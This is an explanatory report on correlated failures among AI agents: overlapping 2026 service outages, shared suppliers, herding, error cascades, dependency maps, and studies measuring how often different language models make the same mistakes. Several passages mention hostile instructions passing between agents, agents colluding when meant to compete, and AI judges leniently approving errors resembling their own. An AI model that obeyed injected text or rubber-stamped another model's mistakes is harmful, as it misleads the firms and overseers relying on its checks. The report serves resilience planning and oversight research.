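# Redundancy and diversity against correlated failures in economies that run on AI agents

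## How AI agents in an economy come to fail together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or changing a record, rather than only producing text for a person to review. Firms and public services now let agents buy, sell, schedule, pay and answer customers. Most of these agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model shared by many different agents and products, and a few companies supply nearly all the leading models. Agents at a bank and a haulage firm can therefore stop or go wrong at the same time, even though the two firms have nothing to do with each other. Failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. The two standard defences are redundancy, having more than one component that can do the same job, and diversity, making those components differ so that they are less likely to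 fail for the same reason.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, three of the most widely used AI services, had overlapping outages. Tauschek (2026) described the sequence in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, and Xinhua (2026) reported each company's stated cause in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*.

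| Service | What failed | Began (US Eastern) | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Website, API, Claude Code, Claude Cowork | 9:26 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An infrastructure issue, with no further detail |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | Website, mobile apps, Grok on X, APIs in two US regions | 9:30 a.m. | About 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 15 ChatGPT components, 4 Codex components | 10:43 a.m. | Fix at 11:17 a.m., incident closed at 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |

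Other companies' software calls a model through an API, so the API failures at Anthropic and SpaceXAI stopped agents as well as people using chat. OpenAI's notice listed only ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so agents that reached OpenAI's models through the API may have kept working.

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared incident records and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had incidents open at once for 93 minutes. The outages themselves probably overlapped for between half an hour and an hour and a half, because OpenAI says its fix was in place after 34 minutes, although its status page later recorded a second spell of errors. Users of Google's Gemini also complained, and outside monitors saw its API failing for about thirty minutes, but Google's service history lists no incident for that day.

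Nobody has confirmed a common cause, meaning a single fault, supplier, input or habit of reasoning that makes several agents fail at once. The best lead is Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. Anthropic was renting all of it for $1.25 billion a month according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, which is consistent with a shared fault there. But Anthropic also buys computing from other suppliers, and it had logged a separate, shorter fault in one Claude model at 8:37, almost an hour before Grok went down. When Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not said whether its problems were connected to the Memphis data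 centre.

OpenAI's outage is harder to explain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* relays a suggestion from users on X that people who could not reach Claude or Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The order of events is consistent with this, and a routing error neither supports it nor rules it out. A failure at one of the big cloud companies is an unlikely cause, because Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime. A claim that Azure's East US region had failed still circulated, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found nothing in Microsoft's status history to support it. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a dependency that no public status page shows. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had published a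 root-cause report when these articles appeared.

Whether the outages shared a cause matters a great deal to anyone planning a backup. A failure domain is everything that one particular fault can take down. If three unrelated faults happened to coincide, the three suppliers are separate failure domains and the timing was bad luck. If a fault in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok, a firm with Claude as its main model and Grok in reserve was paying two suppliers but had only one failure domain. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers cannot judge how likely a repeat is.

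Having many copies also doesn't help when the copies are all alike. Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the world's web traffic, runs its software on many redundant machines across the globe. Tauschek recounts that in November 2025 a change to database permissions doubled the size of one file, Cloudflare's network sent the file everywhere, and the software that handled traffic failed for just over three hours. Such a system is brittle, meaning that it works well in normal conditions but fails widely under an unusual one. In February 2017, an operator's input error removed too much capacity from S3, Amazon's storage service, and many sites that relied on S3 failed. Netflix stayed up because its engineers had designed it to tolerate the loss of components.

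### Four routes to joint failure

The simplest way for AI agents to fail together is for a supplier they share to stop working. A pharmacy chain might buy its ordering agent from one vendor and its backup from another, while both vendors rent space in the same cloud region. If that region fails, the chain has no ordering agent. Something very similar happened in June 2025, when Google Cloud issued a policy update with blank fields. The update spread worldwide within seconds, and many Google services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare products also failed, because a Cloudflare storage service relied on outside storage that went down with Google Cloud. According to Tauschek, customers who had bought from both companies found that they did not have two independent failure domains.

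Agents can also fail together while every service is running normally. For example, a thief sends three shops an invoice with a familiar supplier's letterhead and a new bank account number. Each shop's payment agent runs on a different company's model, but all three accept the letterhead as proof that the invoice is genuine and pay it. Specialists call this correlation risk, as distinct from concentration risk, which comes from many users depending on the same supplier. Adding a second model as a checker helps only if it catches errors that the first model misses.

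Agents can fail together even when none of them makes a mistake. For example, after a storm warning, the purchasing agents of forty hardware shops might each order an extra week's supply of tarpaulins. Each order is sensible on its own, but together they empty the wholesaler and push up the price, and an agent that treats a rising price as a sign of shortage orders still more. Economists call this herding when it happens in markets. Similarly, when one model provider fails, the software of thousands of customers may switch to the same alternative and retry every failed request, which Tauschek warns can overload the remaining service.

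Last, a fault or a bad instruction can pass from agent to agent. Suppose a wholesaler's catalogue agent lists a box of a hundred gloves as a single glove. A hospital needs five thousand gloves, so its stock agent orders five thousand boxes. A transport agent then books the lorries, and a payment agent releases the money. These other agents did their jobs properly, but on bad information. A hostile instruction can spread in the same way if each agent treats text from another as an order. The usual safeguard is segmentation, which divides a system so that a fault stays in the part where it began.

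Real incidents can combine these routes. If Memphis did take down two services and their users then swamped a third, 3 September was a stopped supplier followed by a stampede. A remedy for one route may not work for another. A second supplier helps when the first stops, but it does little about a mistake that both models make, and if everyone has chosen the same second supplier, the stampede will go there. Outages are also easier to notice than shared mistakes. A stopped service shows up on a status page within minutes, whereas payments by three agents to the same thief may come to light only at the end of the quarter, in three separate audits that nobody compares. The public record of joint failures therefore leans heavily towards outages, and the absence of shared mistakes from it is weak evidence that they are rare.

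### Why acting raises the stakes

When software only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it. If the software recommends a payment to a thief's account, a clerk may notice that the account number is new. Clerks in different shops are suspicious of different things, which provides diversity that nobody planned. Giving an AI agent the authority to pay saves the clerks' wages but also removes that diversity.

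Speed makes this worse. Google's faulty update took seconds to spread and hours to repair, and agents that place orders around the clock can commit a good deal of money in that time. Even a plain outage does more harm when it interrupts a task. A chat user who gets an error message loses one reply, but a failed agent request, as Tauschek points out, may interrupt minutes of work and several steps, some of which have already changed things. An agent rebooking a flight, for example, may have cancelled the old one and not yet booked the new one.

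When agents fail, a firm that relied on them may no longer employ enough people who know how to do the task by hand, and those who remain often work through the same failed systems. When a maintenance command cut Meta's services off from the internet in October 2021, the company's internal tools failed too, which slowed the repair. During the 2017 S3 outage, Amazon could not use the administration console for its own status page. Ticong notes that an application built on one vendor's API can switch to another model automatically only if the switching logic is already in place. Otherwise, an engineer has to make the change before work can resume.

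The stakes vary among products sold as agents, depending on the permissions that a firm grants them. An agent that drafts orders for a buyer to approve is still advisory software for these purposes, at least while the buyer actually reads the orders.

### How often the services fail

The most cited count comes from Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. Ookla analysed about 3.7 million US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. It called a day a high-signal disruption day for a service if the service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports over the whole period. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI apps had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of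 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

The rise is real, but smaller and narrower than the raw counts imply. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days. It drew almost no reports until adoption took off in mid-July 2025, and those quiet months lower its median, so ordinary complaints from a much larger public can exceed the threshold of ten times the median. The other three apps had 12 such days between them in early 2026, at least double the total from a year earlier, which was at most 6. ChatGPT had only two because its usual volume, and therefore its threshold, is high, but it also had four of the five largest single days in the data, including one with roughly 68,000 reports.

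The number of complaints also depends as much on the size of the audience as on the fault. On 3 September ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 US reports and Claude at about 1,400, according to Notebookcheck, although Claude was out for far longer. Agents don't file complaints, so a failure that affects only agents is counted only when a person notices it. The same symptom can also come from different layers. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) distinguishes the product that the user sees, the provider's own routing and login systems, the cloud beneath them, and the network services that connect users to all of it. Ookla also counts each service's bad days separately, so we can't tell from its figure of 51 whether those days coincided, which is what matters for correlated failure.

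Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for Claude's API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) describes that level as substandard for business systems. By early September, the providers' published 90-day figures were 99.5% for the same API and, for consumer services, 99.4% for claude.ai and 99.64% for ChatGPT. Notebookcheck converts the two consumer figures to about 13 and 8 hours of disruption.

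Those last two numbers allow a rough check on whether outages at claude.ai and ChatGPT are independent. If they were, both services would be down at once for 0.6% of 0.36% of the time, or about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they were both down for at least 34 minutes, about as much overlap as we would expect in three years. This is consistent with Walker (2026), who in *Widespread AI outage underway* called it unusual for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all to be down at once. It does not prove a connection, because outages last for hours, so chance overlaps would also be rare and long, and the published percentages average over partial failures that some users never noticed.

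### How researchers frame the problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of interacting agents by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with a common goal may fail to coordinate, agents with opposed goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when their designers wanted them to compete. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can cause these failures. Most of what this section has described falls under two of them, network effects and destabilising dynamics. Network effects cover the spread of errors and the vulnerability of populations whose agents are too similar. Destabilising dynamics occur when agents' reactions amplify one another.

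*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, argues that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe as a group. Three of its six failure modes bear directly on joint failure: an unreliable agent's errors cascade through the others, agents built on the same or similar models share a weakness and fail together, and agents conform to one another's conclusions when they should be checking them. The institute wrote for an organisation that controls all of its agents and can test them together before relying on them. Nobody can do that for a whole economy. A pharmacy chain can test its own ordering agent and its backup, but it cannot test the wholesaler's agents or find out what forty competitors will do when the same supplier fails.

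There is more theory than evidence about how these failures happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that evidence from deployed systems is limited. Researchers can at least study supplier outages through status pages and post-mortems, but for the other three routes they still rely largely on experiments and simulations.

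## Mapping what the agents share

A dependency map lists everything an AI agent needs in order to act, alongside the same list for its backup. If an item is on both lists, a single fault in it may stop or mislead both agents. The map doesn't include probabilities, but without one a firm can't tell whether paying a second supplier has given it a second failure domain.

### Drawing the map

A firm can start by picking one action that matters, such as paying for stock, and following a recent instance of it through the agent's logs. This works better than starting from a list of suppliers, which contains only the companies that invoice the firm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* advises firms to make sure they can trace each action back to the model, prompt, retrieved document and tool call behind it. Logs rarely show the cloud region or the building, so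 the firm has to ask its vendor about those layers. It then repeats this process for the backup, using the backup's own logs.

Each layer needs four entries: who else uses it, how critical it is, how quickly the firm could replace it, and whether the backup uses it too. Other users matter because they will be looking for a replacement at the same time if the layer fails. A firm can express how critical a layer is as the time it could manage without it before serious harm. The times below are rough examples, and a firm should replace them with figures from its own rehearsals.

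| Layer | Who else uses it | What the firm loses without it | Time to replace | How a backup can share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data centre | Every tenant of the building | All software running there | Minutes if a copy already runs elsewhere, otherwise weeks | Two cloud companies rent space in one building |
| Cloud region (a group of data centres that a cloud company runs together) | The cloud company's other customers, often including other AI vendors | The agent and its records | Minutes to hours with a standby in another region | Both vendors chose the same popular region |
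| Network and login services | Most of the firm's other systems | Access to the agent, including the means to switch it off | Hours to days | Both agents sign in through one service |
| Model provider | Many other products | The agent's ability to decide anything | Minutes if switching code is in place, otherwise days | The second vendor resells the first provider's model |
| Exact model version | Every product that calls that version | Predictable behaviour, if the provider changes or retires it | Days of retesting | Two brands run on the same version |
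| Agent software, which turns the model's output into actions | Other products that use the same code library | The ability to act | Weeks | Both vendors use the same free library |
| Tools and protocols, such as web search and the formats in which agents send requests | Other agents that call the same tool | Some of the agent's steps | Hours to weeks | Both agents call the same search tool |
| Data feeds | Competitors who buy the same feed | Current facts | Weeks, if it takes a new contract | The checker reads the figure that it should be checking |
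| Payment systems | Other customers of the bank or card network | The ability to pay | Days to weeks | Both agents pay through one bank |
| People who would take over | Every other team with an emergency that day | The last fallback | Months to hire and train | One buyer stands in for both agents |

The urgent rows are those where the backup uses the same component and replacing that component takes longer than the firm can wait. A shop that can go two days without ordering can wait out a three-hour cloud failure, but not the loss of a price feed that takes three weeks to replace. The map also needs a date, since a vendor can change its model version or cloud region without telling anyone.

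### A retailer with two agents

Suppose a chain of pet shops buys a purchasing agent from one vendor and a checking agent from another. The purchasing agent reads the sales records, looks up suppliers with a web search tool, compares prices in a wholesale price feed and drafts an order. The checking agent must review and approve the draft before the chain pays. The two agents run on foundation models from different companies, so the managers call the checker independent.

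The map shows that the two agents could fail together. Their vendors rent from the same cloud region, and both agents call the same search tool and read the same price feed. Both also sign in through the chain's own login service, which nobody had thought of as a supplier.

| Single fault | Effect on both agents | What the chain sees |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud region fails | Both stop | No orders, and an alarm within minutes |
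| The login service fails | Neither can reach the sales records | No orders, and staff may not be able to log in either |
| The search tool fails | One can't find suppliers and the other can't verify them | No orders from new suppliers |
| The price feed stops | Neither has a current price | No orders, or orders at yesterday's prices, depending on the software |
| The price feed carries a wrong price | One orders on it and the other approves it | Nothing unusual until the invoice |
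| The search tool returns a thief's website | One orders from it and the other confirms that it exists | Nothing unusual until the goods fail to arrive |

The first four faults can stop both agents, while the last two leave both running and are likely to cost more. If the feed lists a £32 sack of dog food at £3.20, the purchasing agent orders six months' supply because the price is low. The checker looks up the price in the same feed, finds £3.20 and approves the order.

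Using different foundation models does not protect the chain from any of these six faults, and adding a third model that read the same feed would not help either. Two cheaper repairs would do more. The checker could compare each price with the chain's own past invoices, and it could accept only suppliers whose details staff have confirmed by telephone. If the chain moved the checker to another cloud region, a failure in either region would halt purchasing, because every order needs approval. The move makes sense only if the chain also decides which orders may go ahead when the checker is down.

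### The Zurich and St. Gallen study

*The AI resilience challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, is built around the distinction between concentration risk and correlation risk. The pet shops losing their cloud region is an example of concentration risk, and both agents accepting a false price is an example of correlation risk. The report warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). Between July and September 2026, the researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists in fields such as insurance, technology and law.

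*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes how the team then sorted risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread. The first zone holds limited losses with understandable causes. The second holds identifiable causes that can hit many companies at once, such as a cloud outage. The third holds errors that are hard to understand or for which nobody can say who is liable. The fourth holds systemic risks whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance. Zurich's advice to firms includes mapping dependencies beyond their direct suppliers and testing whether they can override an AI decision or switch to an alternative.

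The study's researchers did not set out to measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The four zones are conceptual and come with no failure probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). Interviews can show which dependencies experienced people worry about, but estimating a frequency would take a count of joint failures across a known number of firms and months, and estimating losses would take claims records. The 36 Zurich executives interviewed have good reason to know the subject, because insurers lose heavily when many customers claim at once. But as colleagues they have probably heard many of the same internal briefings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 36 strangers would be.

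A dependency map is also much better at showing concentration than correlation. It can reveal a shared price feed, but not that two models learned the same bad habit from similar training data, because no supplier or component connects them. Netzwoche reports that such links may be discovered only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at separate companies. Finding them earlier requires testing the models on the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

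### Two outages with hidden shared layers

Even a careful map can miss a layer that the supplier's own engineers have overlooked. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025 began when the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, vanished in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened. One program, the Planner, writes plans for which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out those plans, each in a different zone so that losing one zone won't stop the updates.

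That night one Enactor fell far behind while another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor had checked at the start that its plan was current, but the plan was out of date by the time the Enactor used it to overwrite the newer one at DynamoDB's address. The other Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now live. This left the address record empty and in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. AWS had three Enactors in three zones, but they all ran the same flawed procedure on the same record. The redundancy also made this failure possible, because a single Enactor could not have overwritten another's plan.

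AWS restored the record in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half because other services took longer to recover. It also affected customers who had deliberately chosen other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers using certain kinds of login got errors when they tried to reach the AWS control panel in those regions, so a firm with a standby in Oregon might have had trouble signing in to start it. In every region, some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not run queries because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Customers probably could not have identified that dependency when mapping their systems. AWS's own support site switched to another region as designed, but it still locked customers out because a system holding account details sent it invalid responses, and the engineers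 had prepared only for no response.

In Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, two different programs failed on the same input. The company was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, so both were in service that day. Cloudflare (2025) reports that both read a file that helps to tell automated visitors from people. The software allowed for 200 entries in the file, against about 60 in normal use, and the bad file exceeded the limit. The new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that had chosen to block bots turned away real people. Diversity did help a little, because engineers reduced the damage to two internal services by moving them back to an older version.

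Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot test, which was down too. Those who needed the dashboard to reroute their traffic could not do so. The map therefore needs a row for login services that records whether staff can still reach the controls when the supplier fails. Less than three weeks later, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the network failed again for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications behind it.

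### Coincidence and the rush to patch

During the November outage, Cloudflare's public status page also went down. The page ran entirely on other companies' equipment and its failure turned out to be a coincidence, but it led some of the engineers to suspect an attack on both. A year later, in November 2026, much of the public made a similar inference when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical failures within days of one another. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link or of an attack. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade.

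Neither the timing of the events nor an official denial within days of them settles whether they had a common cause. To establish one, investigators would need to find a component that all five organisations used and records showing that it failed first. Other users of the same component should have had trouble as well. Nobody has produced such evidence. The same caution applies to the three AI services that went down together on 3 September, although the Memphis data centre is a possible common cause in that case.

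AI may still be indirectly connected to the outages. AI tools are finding security flaws quickly, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers strike. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that this rush can cause glitches, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more such outages in the coming months, and Oman Observer's *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) contains a similar forecast. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, says the frightening part is that nobody attacked these systems.

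A rush to patch can become a common cause of failure. Say an AI tool finds a hole in a widely used login library on Monday. By Tuesday night thousands of firms have installed the fix, many without the usual trial on a few machines. If the fix has a bug, they all fail together, and a firm whose main agent and backup both use the library loses both. In a similar case in 2024, which Cueto says the Zurich study also cites, a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. Outages can cluster even when firms are patching unrelated things, because they are all skipping checks in the same week.

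A dependency map should therefore record who can push an update to each layer and whether the main agent and the backup receive it at the same time. Patching the backup a day later would catch many bad updates before they reach it, but it also leaves the backup open to attackers for that day, which may be too long if criminals are already using the flaw that the patch fixes.

### The regulators' view, and what suppliers keep quiet

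A firm can map most of its own dependencies, but it usually can't find out who else depends on the same supplier. A regulator can find out by collecting maps from many firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed measures for doing so in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

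The board's indicators for supplier dependence include the share of a bank's AI applications that other companies supply, and indirect exposure through ordinary software that turns out to rely on AI. For criticality, the board suggests registers of AI services whose failure could significantly impair an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. An authority would measure concentration by counting how many critical services depend on one provider or on several closely connected ones, since the same company may sell the cloud, the model and the chips. Indicators of substitutability cover the cost and time of switching and the number of competitive alternatives. An authority would also count the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI, and calculate their share of the sector's assets.

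Most of this is still a proposal. When the board surveyed its members in early 2025, fewer than half the respondents collected AI data every year, and none collected it more often. The board found little evidence that authorities were examining substitutability in depth, and those that asked about criticality tended to rely on the institutions' own judgement. The best public figures it found came from a British survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most popular model providers made up 44% of all the providers firms named, up from 18%. The trend is clear, but these figures count mentions, not the volume or importance of the work, and firms rated only about 16% of the outside implementations as highly material. The figures also date from before agents were common,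 so they are a poor guide to how much now depends on those providers.

Suppliers' own suppliers are the hardest to map. Few banks buy AI chips, for instance, but many depend on chip makers through their cloud providers. A bank can question a vendor it pays, but it has no contract with that vendor's suppliers. It uses some foundation models and free software libraries with no formal contract at all. Financial supervisors have no authority over many AI companies and generally don't include them in surveys. Vendors also have commercial reasons not to disclose what they rely on, since rivals would learn about their capacity and costs from a list of computing contracts, and attackers would benefit from a list of components.

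Until the law requires more disclosure, a firm can write "unknown" in the empty cells and treat each one as shared with the backup. It can also ask narrower questions. A vendor that won't list its suppliers may still agree to state in the contract whether losing a particular cloud region would stop its service.

Outages provide some of the missing information. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price movements were associated with ChatGPT outages, evidence that some investors were relying on it. A firm can look for its own dependencies by recording which of its systems slow down or fail when a large supplier goes down. If a backup that was assumed to be independent is among them, the map needs correcting.

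## Measuring how often different models make the same mistake

To find shared tendencies that a dependency map misses, researchers compare different models' answers to the same questions. They have published many comparisons since 2025, but they count shared mistakes in different ways, so 60% in one paper and 0.77 in another may measure different things.

### Two models and ten invoices

Suppose a firm tests two models on ten old invoices. Each model must decide whether to pay each invoice, hold it, query it with the supplier or reject it, and the firm already knows the right decision in each case.

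| Invoice | Right decision | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Both right |
| 6 | Hold | Pay | Hold | Only A wrong |
| 7 | Reject | Reject | Query | Only B wrong |
| 8 | Hold | Pay | Pay | Both wrong, same answer |
| 9 | Reject | Pay | Pay | Both wrong, same answer |
| 10 | Query | Pay | Reject | Both wrong, different answers |

Each model is wrong on four of the ten invoices, and both are wrong on three. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 16% of the invoices (0.4 × 0.4). The observed rate is 30%, nearly twice that.

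The firm should also count how often the models give the same wrong answer. They do so on two of the three invoices that both get wrong, or 67%. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On invoice 10 the models give different wrong answers, so a firm that compares them would know to look more closely. On invoices 8 and 9 it would see agreement and pay.

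Error correlation measures how strongly one model's mistakes go with another's on the same questions. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always fail together. To calculate it, take the share of questions that both get wrong, subtract what independence predicts, and divide by √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For the invoices this gives (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.24, or 0.58. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same relation the other way round, with ρ for the error correlation:

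both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on how accurate the models are. Making the models more different shrinks only the second.

Counting how often two models agree is a misleading measure of shared mistakes, because models also agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The two invoice models are both right or both wrong 80% of the time, while their accuracy would lead us to expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The excess is 28 points out of a possible 48, or 0.58 again.

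Error consistency still counts invoice 10 as agreement, although the models made different mistakes there. Goel and colleagues therefore designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts only identical answers as agreement. The invoice models give identical answers 70% of the time. By chance, they would do so 41% of the time, because they would both be right on 36% of invoices and would match on a third of the 16% that both would get wrong. CAPA is then (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.49. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities when they report them, so it treats two models that give the same option 51% and 49% as close to agreeing, even though their final answers differ.

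Even the chance rate can be wrong if a model has a favourite answer. Model A chooses "pay" every time it errs, and model B does so in half of its errors, so these tendencies alone would make them match on about half of their joint errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions and counting how many still match. The method is sound, but the sample of 46 questions is too small to settle how far the actual matches exceed that count. A firm should also look at the uncorrected figure, since a thief can exploit two agents that both pay when in doubt.

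### What the large comparisons found

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a hiring task of their own, in which models rated how well a résumé suited a job.

| Dataset | Models | Questions per model | Result | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | Same wrong answer in 42% of joint errors | 12.7% |
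| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | Same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors | 33% |
| Résumé ratings | 20 | 1,800 | Correlation of about 0.65 between errors, judged against human ratings | 0 |

The chance rates differ because most HuggingFace questions have ten options and Helm's have four. On both leaderboards, almost every pair of models matched more often than expected by chance. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A firm that used one to check the other would have gained little protection from having two vendors.

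They then estimated what makes a pair of models agree more on errors. On HuggingFace, a shared company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by another 7.6. On Helm, where many of the models are commercial products, a shared company added only 2.2 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace.

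Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so little of the trend can be explained by strong models failing only on the hardest questions, where every model fails.

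They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's answers 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An agent that checks another agent's work may therefore be most lenient with the errors it would have made itself.

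The hiring task shows how this could affect people outside the firm. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms ranked them with different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error.

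### Forecasts and calculations

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average was still 0.78 after removing 154 questions suspected of this. Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single forecaster with some noise.

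The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome, which is enough to make the errors correlate. If two programs drew their forecasts at random between 0 and 1 for a set of events, half of which happen, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, even though the programs share no knowledge or reasoning. Spiro's comparison with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, relies on an earlier study and may not compare like with like.

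A better sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They overestimated most on roughly the same topics where human forecasters had overestimated before ChatGPT existed. The study covered only five topics, so this overlap could be chance, but if it holds, a person who reviews a model's forecast may share its bias.

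*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) reports more moderate figures. It tested five models on 500 everyday calculations, such as loan balances and body mass index, and they got between 45% and 63% right. The correlation between two models' right and wrong answers ranged from about 0.38 (ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 0.65 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). By the formula above, the first pair would both be wrong on about 28% of the tasks, and the second pair on about 42%. The second pair's lower accuracy accounts for roughly half of that gap.

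ORCA records only whether an answer is right, so it doesn't show how often two models reach the same wrong figure. In one example, the correct balance of a savings account was $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. All three count as failing together, but anyone comparing their answers would have seen a problem. About a third of the errors ORCA counts are small rounding differences.

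Legal questions can produce the opposite pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one option was wrong but attractive. Kim and colleagues note that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others. Some shared mistakes may therefore reflect how people write exam questions. But real tasks also have attractive wrong answers, and people can create them deliberately, for example by forging a letterhead.

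### Does changing provider help?

A firm worried about shared mistakes will usually first consider buying its second model from another company. Kim and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since models from the same company made more similar errors on both leaderboards. But Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that deploying models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failure, which they think is capability.

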